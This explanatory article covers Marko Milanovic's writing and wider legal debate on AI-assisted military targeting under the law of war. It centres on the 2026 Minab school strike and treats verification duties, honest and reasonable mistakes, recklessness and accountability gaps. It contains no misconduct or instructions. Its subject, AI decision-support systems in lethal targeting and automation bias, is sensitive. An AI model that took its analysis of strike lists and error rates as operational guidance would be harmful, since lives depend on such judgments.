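# Marko Milanovic on AI-assisted targeting and the law of war

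## Who is Marko Milanovic, and which rules of war does AI-assisted targeting engage?

Marko Milanovic is Professor of Public International Law at the University of Reading and a prolific commentator on the law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict. This law governs how the parties to a war may fight it and covers every attack, including those on targets that soldiers picked with the help of artificial intelligence. Several armies now use software that sifts intelligence and proposes people or buildings to strike. When such a strike kills civilians by mistake, lawyers ask whether the state broke the law and whether any person committed a crime. Milanovic's closest known writing on the subject concerns an American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026.

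He studied law in Belgrade, Michigan and Cambridge, and clerked at the International Court of Justice in 2006–07. His University of Reading staff profile, *Professor Marko Milanovic*, lists him as current co-general editor of the Tallinn Manual 3.0, a continuing project on how international law applies in cyberspace. It also lists him as current Special Adviser on Cyber-Enabled Crimes to the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court in The Hague that tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* reported that the Prosecutor's office consulted him on its policy on such crimes. In 2024 he sat on an expert panel that advised the Prosecutor on arrest warrants against Hamas and Israeli leaders.

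Neither post makes him a specialist in AI weapons. His earlier British Academy fellowship, to study the law on intelligence sharing in multinational military operations, may be as relevant. An officer who acts on a program's output, like one who acts on an ally's intelligence, depends on work they cannot fully check.

### His part in EJIL:Talk!

Much of his commentary has appeared on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He began writing there in December 2008, while a doctoral student at Cambridge, after the blog's founders invited him to contribute for "a few weeks". He was later an editor for 13 years. At the turn of 2026, he announced in a post titled *Happy New Year; Farewell (Not Really)* that he was resigning as editor and leaving the journal's Executive Board, but would keep writing for the blog.

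Descriptions of him as its current editor are therefore out of date. His profile at Doughty Street Chambers, the London barristers' chambers where he is an academic expert, still presents him as co-editor, while the University of Reading describes the role in the past tense.

The editor's job changed during his tenure. In the blog's early years it was mostly writing posts, according to *EJIL News!*, the journal's notice of his departure on EJIL: Talk!. In recent years it has meant deciding on dozens of submissions every week, corresponding with authors and fixing technical faults. Four new editors joined in May 2025, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Four new editors appointed to EJIL:Talk!* (2025), making him one of seven editors for the rest of his last year. By his own account, the blog published around a third of the submissions it received in 2025 and rejected many publishable posts. Almost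 everything it published was unsolicited, apart from occasional symposia.

A post's appearance on EJIL:Talk! is not evidence that Milanovic agreed with it, or even that he was the editor who handled it. The blog also published direct attacks on his views, including an August 2025 reply by the lawyer Guglielmo Verdirame to a piece on the recognition of Palestine that Milanovic had published there a week earlier.

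Milanovic's list of the 20 most-read EJIL: Talk! posts of 2025 includes none on autonomous weapons or AI targeting. Eight of the posts are his own, on subjects such as the use of force against Iran and the proof of genocide. The blog took up autonomous weapons in October 2026 with *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), sceptically subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which discusses a report that a UN group of government experts adopted that September. Milanovic had stepped down from his editorial role nine months earlier, so the post cannot be taken as his position. Other legal blogs, among them Opinio Juris, Völkerrechtsblog, Lawfare and Just Security, carried much of the 2026 argument over Minab.

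### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Two kinds of technology come up in this debate, and the law treats the human differently in each. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It matches what its sensors detect against a stored target profile. A person may be watching and able to override it, but the weapon can fire without them. It does not have to use AI, and some classifications include landmines.

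An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information or recommendations to people, who make the decision. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions: describing, such as flagging a vehicle in satellite images; forecasting, such as predicting where enemy troops will move; and recommending an action. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes two Israeli systems used in Gaza. The Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups.

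The two technologies are also used at different stages of an operation. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing a list of targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in the attack phase. Decision-support systems can be used in several phases, including developing the target list, which may happen long before the attack. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can destroy it at once, but if a decision-support system makes the same error, the passengers die only if people accept the output and act on it.

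Both technologies are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that forces use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Their use against people is newer. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, with AI identifying the targets. Decision support has been used on a larger scale. According to JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, American forces acknowledged using AI to compile and sort a target list in the 2026 war with Iran, which reportedly led to more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours.

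At that speed, the two technologies become harder to distinguish. A system that only recommends is nominally under human control, but people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should (automation bias), and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the person can become a passive approver. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) goes further, arguing that a target profile produced by software may give operators too little substance to judge whether the target is lawful, so requiring a person to approve each strike does not by itself secure human judgment. The argument is persuasive for a bad system in a hurried command post but weaker for decision support in general, because the same software can also show an analyst that a building has children's murals on its walls, if the analyst has time to look.

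Diplomats have spent over a decade on autonomous weapons and far less time on decision support. Dorsey and Bo call its risks overlooked in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. In the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025), a group of scholars appealing for regulation described the systems as largely unregulated. They are unregulated in the sense that no treaty deals with them specifically, but the general law still applies. As Davit Khachatryan points out in an essay on targeting algorithms, the UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that IHL covers military AI at every stage of its life cycle.

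### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The fullest statement of the rules on attacks is in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

**Distinction** is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 states it in general terms. Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as bombardment not aimed at a specific military objective. Article 52 protects civilian objects and sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The reference to current circumstances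 matters for any system that runs on stored data. A warehouse full of rockets is a lawful target, but it stops being one if the army clears it out and a bakery moves in, even if a database still lists it as a military objective. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a home or a school, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

**Proportionality** applies after distinction, when a lawful target has civilians near it. Article 51 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a truck carrying a few crates of ammunition is parked beside an occupied block of flats. The truck is a military objective, but bombing it there would almost certainly be unlawful if dozens of residents were likely to die. The same strike on an empty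 road would be lawful. The test concerns what the attacker expected before the strike, and the treaty sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. Software can estimate how many people are in the flats, but deciding whether their deaths would be excessive requires a value judgment that a better estimate does not settle.

**Precautions in attack** are the steps an attacker must take to comply with the other two rules. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

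The strike on a school in Minab illustrates the duty to verify. Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, sets out the reported facts in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was physically separate, and out-of-date American intelligence still marked it as a military site. An internal American inquiry attributed this to human error and denied that the technology was the cause. Gbele explains that "feasible" means practicable at that moment, given the information, time and technical means available. A commander who relies on an intelligence agency must still assess how reliable its information is. Gbele draws on Milanovic, who argued that journalists had identified the building as a school from open sources alone. If reporters could do that, the check was probably feasible for the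 US military too.

Israel has never signed Additional Protocol I, and the United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but have not ratified it, so the treaty itself binds none of them. They are still bound by customary international law, the rules that arise when states generally follow a practice because they consider it legally required. The Red Cross committee's 2005 study of customary IHL includes distinction, proportionality and the main precautions, and Gbele also treats the duty to verify as custom. The United States and Israel accept the core of all three rules.

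Some details are less settled. The United States criticised the study's method in 2006, and for years the Pentagon denied in its law of war manual that customary law includes a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. In 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In an argument about Gaza or Minab, then, the main rules are agreed, and the disputes are about what they require of an attacker who is unsure.

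### A breach by a state and a crime by a person

A state breaches IHL when conduct it is responsible for, such as an attack by its armed forces, violates one of these rules. It must then stop the violation and make reparation. A state's breach carries no prison sentence, and a finding against the state does not require proof that a particular officer had a guilty mind, although what the attackers knew or expected can affect whether they broke the rule.

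A war crime is a serious violation for which an individual bears criminal responsibility. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that many violations are not war crimes. The Third Geneva Convention, for example, requires a canteen in every prisoner-of-war camp. A state that fails to provide one breaks the treaty, but no prosecutor would charge the camp commandant with a war crime.

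For attacks, the difference is mostly the attacker's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, makes it a crime to direct an attack *intentionally* against civilians or civilian objects. Its version of proportionality is also narrower than the rule that binds states. It applies only when the attacker knows the attack will cause civilian harm, and the harm must be "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" military advantage. So an attack can be disproportionate under Additional Protocol I without being a crime under the Rome Statute.

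The Rome Statute does not list failure to verify a target as a crime, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to check a target may serve as evidence at trial that the attackers intended to hit civilians or knowingly accepted the risk. Whether accepting the risk is enough is part of a long-running dispute over recklessness, which means going ahead despite awareness of a serious risk. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. Additional Protocol I refers to acts committed "wilfully", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted as including recklessness. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, relies on recklessness to argue that the Minab strike may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative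 and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), by the legal scholar Marta Bo, places accidents involving military AI outside the definitions of war crimes when there is neither intent nor knowledge.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran nevertheless concluded in 2026 that the United States had committed war crimes in its strikes there. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, first address the narrower question of whether the strike violated IHL. They leave American accountability to a separate article published the next day, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary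 School Part II*.

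## When is a mistaken attack lawful, and may an attacker rely on an AI's identification of a target?

On 8 January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran first blamed a mechanical fault, then admitted that its forces had fired by mistake. Iranian missiles had struck American bases in Iraq the same day, and the unit that fired apparently mistook the airliner for an incoming missile. About a week later Milanovic published a three-part series on EJIL:Talk!, *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, which asked how international law treats state agents who kill because they have the facts wrong. Most national legal systems deal with such mistakes in their criminal law, but Milanovic found a "significant gap" in the literature on international law and offered the series as a "conversation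 starter".

*The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), a law review article on the same incident, sets out three possible answers: an honest mistake might excuse the state, the mistake might have to be both honest and reasonable, or the state might be liable however careful it was. Milanovic mostly favours the second, but his answer varies with the body of law.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Milanovic's position is clearest for IHL. He argues that an honest but unreasonable mistake "would inevitably" violate IHL, because whoever makes it has failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. In his view, the rules on precautions therefore contain "an objective reasonableness requirement". No rule deals expressly with a mistake that is both honest and reasonable, but he infers from the rules as a whole that if an attacker respects all of them, the mistaken death of a civilian does not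 in itself break the law. Hathaway and Khan (2024) quote and criticise the series in *“Mistakes” in War*, a study of civilian deaths from American air strikes.

He illustrates the difference with two NATO attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999. In one, a pilot bombed a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross, and the bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing, fired again and hit the train again. Ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia split over whether the second shot was reckless, but agreed that the incident did not warrant an investigation.

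In the other attack, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The crew took it for a Yugoslav supply directorate because they used an outdated map. Milanovic considers this mistake honest but probably not reasonable, since there were "plenty of feasible precautions" against it. The crew could hardly have checked the address from the air, so the fault must lie largely with the people who prepared the target. The test therefore has to cover the whole process that led to the strike, including any software.

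He is more cautious about self-defence, where the issue is whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could mean that only a real attack is enough, however convincing the false alarm. Some state practice supports a different reading. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack. Britain, France, Germany and several other states seemed to agree. Milanovic tentatively accepts an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, but only for "on-the-spot defensive reactions" that leave no time for deliberation. A government that went to war over a mistaken AI forecast after days of discussion would fall outside that exception.

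Milanovic judged the downing of PS752 under human rights law. He concluded that even if Iran's mistake was honest, it was not reasonable, and that Iran was responsible for violating the victims' rights. A state can also be liable when the person who fired is not at fault. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The judges accepted that the soldiers' honest belief could justify the shooting, but still found that Britain had violated the right to life because of how it had planned and controlled the operation.

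Criminal law is the most lenient toward a mistaken attacker. Under the Rome Statute, an attacker who honestly believes the target is military lacks the required intent, even if the belief is unreasonable. Hathaway and Khan report that Milanovic relies on the Rome Statute here, and they disagree with him about whether its standard applies outside the ICC.

### A radar that could not recognise airliners

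Milanovic made this argument to the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*, which he wrote with Sangeeta Shah for a human rights centre at the University of Nottingham. Part of the case concerned Flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner that a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Milanovic and Shah proposed that the right to life obliges states to take all feasible precautions against acting on "unverified – and possibly incorrect – information" about a target. Under their proposal, a state would not violate that right, even if civilians died, if the people in charge had taken every feasible precaution, including steps to verify the target.

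The court came close to ruling on machine identification in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). The missile launcher's own radar could recognise its side's military aircraft as a "friend", but it labelled every other aircraft, including airliners, a "foe". The judges accepted that whoever fired most likely believed the target was a military aircraft. They held that using the launcher on its own, with no other means of identifying targets, violated distinction, and that the duty to take precautions required further checks. Russia had produced no evidence of such checks, and the court inferred that there had been none.

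The court did not adopt Milanovic's view. It left open whether an honest and reasonable mistake avoids a breach of distinction, because nobody had shown such a mistake. But like him, it treated it as important whether those in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target. The United States and Israel are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling does not bind them. Its reasoning would still be awkward for any army that acts on a program's label alone or refuses to disclose what checks it made.

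### Which mistakes are reasonable?

Hathaway and Khan object that requiring a mistake to be reasonable does not explain which mistakes are reasonable. Milanovic points to feasible precautions, but then the answer depends on what was feasible. Hathaway and Khan also object that his test resembles negligence, which means that the attacker should have known of the risk. For the crime of attacking civilians, the International Committee of the Red Cross requires at least recklessness, which means knowingly taking the risk. This second objection is weaker because the committee's standard concerns individual guilt, and Hathaway and Khan concede that Milanovic may not have meant his test for criminal cases.

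Their evidence poses a harder problem for him. They analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The recurring failures included misidentified targets, reliance on inadequate video and failure to consult public information. An officer who had only a poor video may have made a reasonable mistake, but it is harder to excuse a military that keeps giving its officers poor video after years of such mistakes.

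Hathaway and Khan argue that states are legally obliged to correct systems that lead to repeated errors. They do not analyse AI, but they ask in a footnote whether a state must detect and fix errors in an AI system. The case for such a duty seems stronger for software, because the same flaw can affect every command post that uses it. Some scholars, including Yaël Ronen and Rebecca Crootof, have proposed holding states strictly liable for serious violations, whether or not a mistake was reasonable, but states have not accepted this.

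### Verifying an AI recommendation

IHL does not prohibit the use of AI to identify targets, as JusticeInfo notes, so an attacker may treat a system's output as evidence. What else the attacker must do to verify the target depends heavily on the time available. A commander whose base is under rocket fire may have two minutes to decide whether the software has found the launcher, while one who has had a building on a target list for three weeks has had time to obtain a new photograph.

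Software can make more checks feasible, for instance by finding recent images or public records in seconds, but it can also leave less time for them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the speed and scale of these systems reduce the opportunities for verification. The law is unsettled on whether an army can justify inadequate checks by a shortage of time that it created by generating more targets than its analysts can check. The emphasis on planning in *McCann* suggests that it cannot.

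Errors can enter long before anyone sees a recommendation. The data may be old, or an enemy may have planted it. The developers may have trained the system on too few examples from the kind of town where the army now uses it, or set it to catch more targets even though this causes more false alarms. The system may then classify a clinic as a workshop. Gbele, writing on Völkerrechtsblog, cites the scholar Wolf as saying that errors arise particularly when objects are classified. The screen may show a confidence score but not the age of the photograph it is based on. Even if the recommendation is correct, a displaced family may move into the building between approval and attack.

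A check is useful only if it could reveal such an error. An analyst who compares the recommendation with the database it came from will not find the mistake, because both contain it.

Gbele argues that the duty to verify must include measures to ensure that the AI system is accurate and reliable. This goes further than settled law. As she acknowledges, the commentary on Additional Protocol I suggests that the duty concerns the checks needed for a particular attack, not the general regulation of military technology. But even on the narrower reading, a commander needs to know how often the system is wrong to judge how far to rely on its recommendation.

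A high accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A system detects 90 of the military buildings and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. It classifies about 98 per cent of all buildings correctly. But its list of flagged buildings contains 90 military buildings and 198 civilian ones, so about two in three are civilian. A commander who knows only the 98 per cent figure may think a quick check of each flagged building is enough.

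The commander should also know how old the data is, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and what it cannot detect. The law sets no minimum accuracy. Some scholars, including Michael Schmitt, would let an attacker accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. That is defensible for a missile launcher about to fire, but it could also excuse weak evidence when commanders most want to strike.

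### Does IHL require human judgment?

The Red Cross committee believes the output of these systems may inform the legal judgments IHL requires but may not replace them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I gives this view some support, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and its drafters in the 1970s had people in mind. But it does not expressly require a person to make each identification. Some scholars describe the standard for targeting decisions as due diligence and would hold a machine that performs the task for a human to at least that standard, which implies that an army could delegate the task.

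With decision support, a person still approves each target, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can make the approval a formality. An analyst who has seen a system get it right a hundred times may stop looking for errors. The bias can also make people miss things the software did not flag, such as a school beside a barracks. Armies can reduce the problem by showing analysts the evidence and its date, and by having them record their own assessment before they see the system's.

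There is also a serious case that AI could improve compliance with the law of war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons are free of the cognitive biases and negative emotions that distort human targeting. The *Vincennes* incident supports his argument. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had correctly shown the Iranian airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Hathaway and Khan's records also contain many errors that people made without AI.

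Marta Bo, replying to Heller in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. She also considers the comparison between the two flawed. The comparison is especially unhelpful for decision support, where people and software work together.

Milanovic's 2020 test and the 2023 brief address whether an attacker took adequate care, so they do not settle the debate over whether a human must make the judgment. Of the issues here, his work is most relevant to feasibility. His point about open sources and the Minab school would apply equally to a target proposed by software.

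### One building, unchecked and checked

Suppose a system flags a two-storey building as a rocket workshop, based on an 18-month-old photograph of military trucks in the yard and phone signals linked to two suspected fighters. The analyst has an hour to decide, but she believes the recommendation and approves the target within a minute. She does not check a satellite image from that morning, available on the same screen, which shows ambulances. The building is now a clinic, and the strike kills nine patients.

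The analyst's mistake is honest but unreasonable, because an easily feasible check would have exposed it. On Milanovic's view, the state has therefore violated IHL, though it would not be liable if honesty were enough. The analyst herself would probably not be guilty of a war crime under the Rome Statute, because she believed the target was military.

Now suppose that she opens the morning's image and sees no ambulances, just covered trucks and men unloading crates. She finds no clinic on public maps or on the military's list of protected sites. A colleague who has not seen the system's recommendation also thinks the building is a military depot. She approves the target, and again nine patients die. The clinic had moved in overnight, and the crates held its equipment.

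This time her mistake is honest and, on these facts, probably reasonable. If the attackers also took the other feasible precautions, there would be no violation of IHL under Milanovic's approach. The state might offer the families money without admitting liability, as states often do. Under strict liability, it would owe them compensation.

Opening the image would not have been enough. If cloud had hidden the yard, the analyst would have needed another source. If the image had shown ambulances and she had approved the strike anyway, it would be hard to believe her mistake was even honest.

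The second version is harder to judge if the army's tests had shown that two in three such recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told her. Her mistake might still be reasonable, but the state's position would be much weaker, since *McCann* covers the planning behind an operation as well as the conduct of the person who fires. Milanovic and Shah likewise ask what "the persons in charge of the targeting process" did to verify the target. Those persons could include the officers who knew the test results and kept them from her.

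## Who is responsible when AI contributes to an unlawful strike?

At Minab, as in the imagined strike on the clinic, some of the people behind the attack may have known that the information was unreliable. That would make it hard for the United States to call its mistake reasonable, but it would not show that anyone committed a crime. A criminal court has to ask what each defendant knew, and the people who knew the records were old may not have chosen the target.

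### The strike on the school

The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, during lessons. According to Orenstein's legal analysis of the attack, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. The lowest comes from an opinion piece in The Standard, *America’s slaughter of Iran’s innocents must have consequences*, and includes 120 children. Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey, on Opinio Juris, give at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites an Iranian figure of at least 168, and Kumar gives 175 or more. The sources do not always count the same people. Orenstein's figure of at least 165 includes teachers and parents, while Gbele, on Völkerrechtsblog, gives the same number for schoolgirls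 alone. Several accounts call it a girls' school, but The Standard lists 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

President Trump at first denied American responsibility. According to Rona, the Pentagon had conceded it by the end of March, but Woodcock and Dorsey noted in July that it had still issued no official statement.

The outdated record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data used for the coordinates. Gbele explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against material from a second agency, which provides satellite imagery. Apparently, nobody checked it adequately.

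DIA staff may have known about the problem. Woodcock and Dorsey cite press reports that staff knew parts of the database relevant to Minab were outdated, and that someone had questioned the school's classification years earlier. They also rely on a former DIA analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required developed targets to be reviewed every three to five years, that many records had gone years without a review, and that the leadership considered this acceptable. His account of the leadership's attitude is an allegation, but it would matter a great deal in any legal proceedings.

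Much less is known about the part AI played. Palantir's Maven Smart System sifts satellite and surveillance data and highlights places of interest to analysts. The imagery agency uses it, and Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly worked within it during the war. None of this shows that Maven proposed the school or that anyone consulted it about the building. Orenstein reports that investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted system or both, and that officials thought an AI error unlikely. Amnesty International USA complained that the public still had no further information about AI's role. It pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

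Woodcock and Dorsey nevertheless write that AI "folded" the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed. That is plausible, but the reporting they cite has stronger evidence about the stale database than about Maven's role. Gbele more carefully discusses what would follow "if" the system was used.

### Milanovic's point about open sources

Milanovic's post on the strike, *AI and the Commission and Facilitation of International Crimes*, had appeared on EJIL:Talk! by early April 2026. According to its subtitle, the post discusses accountability gaps. Gbele takes from it only the point about journalists and open sources, from which she herself infers that the American military could have made the same check. She does not report his conclusions about accountability gaps or those who facilitate crimes, so the arguments discussed here on those subjects come from other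 scholars.

An obvious objection to Gbele's inference is that journalists knew which building to look at because a missile had just hit it, while the military had thousands of candidates. Gbele cites a report of nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days, and Woodcock and Dorsey cite one of about 5,000 in 96 hours. The higher figure averages roughly one target every 70 seconds. No analyst could research each building at that pace the way a newspaper researched this one.

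The school was a fixed building, and Prospect (2026) reports that it had been separate from the military compound since 2016, so the objection is weaker here than it would be for a truck that appeared on a road that morning. The United States also chose when to start the bombing, so it could have checked the opening day's targets beforehand or left unchecked buildings off the list. Software may even weaken the military's excuse, since a program that can sort thousands of targets should also be able to flag every record that nobody has reviewed for five years.

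Milanovic's point is therefore good evidence that the United States failed to take feasible precautions, a breach that Rona considers almost certain. It is weaker evidence of a crime, because an officer who could have known about the school may not have known.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing a fact, such as that a building is a school, means being aware of it. The crime of attacking civilian objects also requires that the attacker intended a civilian object to be the target.

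Suppose four officers each approve a strike on the same school. They differ only in what they believe about the building.

| The officer's belief | Usual legal term | Guilty on a strict reading? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a school, and she wants to destroy it | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |
| It is a school, and she is indifferent to that | Knowledge | Yes | Yes |
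| It may well be a school, but she goes ahead | Recklessness | No | Yes |
| It is a barracks, though a simple check would have shown otherwise | Negligence | No | No |

The argument is about the third officer. Lawyers from continental Europe often call a version of her state of mind *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result as a real possibility and accepts it. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads Article 30 as excluding both *dolus eventualis* and recklessness. ICC judges have mostly agreed since the *Bemba* case in 2009.

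The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises Marta Bo's argument that intent should be read more broadly for war crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities, so that it includes some forms of knowing risk-taking. An officer who knowingly accepts a serious risk of killing civilians would then be criminally responsible even without wanting them to die.

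Her proposal has a good moral case, since the third officer is much closer to the second than to the fourth. It also has textual support, since Article 30 allows exceptions and the war crimes provisions arguably supply one. But Article 22 requires judges to construe crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. A court that follows that rule will find it difficult to read "intentionally" as including recklessness.

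Even the broader reading might not produce a conviction over Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably "reckless disregard towards civilian harm". But an analyst who had warned that the database was outdated may have had no part in the attack, and the commander who approved the target may never have heard the warning. Woodcock and Dorsey also ask whether the military authorities "knew or should have known" of the danger, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. A prosecutor would need evidence about particular people, such as a message showing that the officer who approved the school as a target had read the earlier doubts about it.

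The UN fact-finding mission's finding of war crimes, whose reasoning drew criticism in September 2026, faces the same difficulty. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum treated the violation separately from accountability, which helps clarify how Milanovic's point about open sources applies. His point bears heavily on whether the law was violated, but only indirectly on whether anyone is guilty.

An ICC trial over Minab is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation.

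Orenstein, in a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), points to another possibility under American military law: Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. This charge fits the reported facts much better than a war crimes charge. But the American military would have to prosecute its own people, possibly including senior officers who had tolerated the state of the database.

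### Does AI create the gap?

An accountability gap arises when serious harm is done but no person can be held legally responsible for it. At Minab, the gap would concern only individuals, because the United States is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether the error began with an analyst, a database or a language model.

International criminal law left such gaps long before anyone used AI to find targets. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, but nobody stood trial. An old map and poor checking had caused the bombing, and if the American inquiry into Minab is right, the cause there was much the same.

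Kevin Jon Heller uses this point to defend autonomous weapons. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo's reply to him, Heller sees no difference between an accident caused by such a weapon and a soldier's mistaken killing of civilians, which the law treats as a non-criminal accident. He thinks the accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are larger than those created by using human soldiers alone.

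Bo agrees that such accidents are not war crimes, but rejects the human soldier as the yardstick. She is also less willing to leave the law as it is, since she argues for including risk-taking. Heller's position is more consistent, because it would be odd to imprison an officer for trusting software when the law excuses her for trusting an old map. But a gap for human mistakes isn't acceptable just because it already exists, and Bo's broader standard could narrow the gap for both human and AI mistakes.

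Heller's test is also ambiguous about whether "larger" means a higher rate or a higher total. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a year without AI and hits the wrong target in 10 of them. With decision support it halves its error rate but makes 5,000 strikes, so it hits the wrong target 25 times and there are more victims for whose harm nobody is held responsible. Comparing rates may be fairer, but the total reflects how many civilians die. The total seems the better measure if the software is the reason for the extra strikes.

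AI can also make existing gaps harder to close. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that these systems obscure how information reaches a decision, making it difficult to trace what information people had or ignored. Bo, speaking about Maven at a UN exchange reported by the Asser Institute, identified problems with proving intent and knowledge, with automation bias and with mistake of fact. An officer who trusted the system has a ready defence, that she believed the target was military because of what it showed her, and a more convincing interface strengthens that defence. Good records would help, particularly a log of what the system displayed and which documents the officer opened. Software could leave more evidence than a conversation in a command post, if the army keeps the log and hands it over.

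There is no comparable gap when someone deliberately uses AI to kill civilians. A commander who knows that a list consists mainly of civilians and orders the strikes anyway has the required intent, and the program is only a tool.

### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

A commander can also be liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires only that a military commander *should have known* about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. That standard could help establish liability for Minab, where senior officers allegedly tolerated an outdated database, but it applies only if subordinates committed a crime. If everyone below the commander honestly believed the school was a barracks, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

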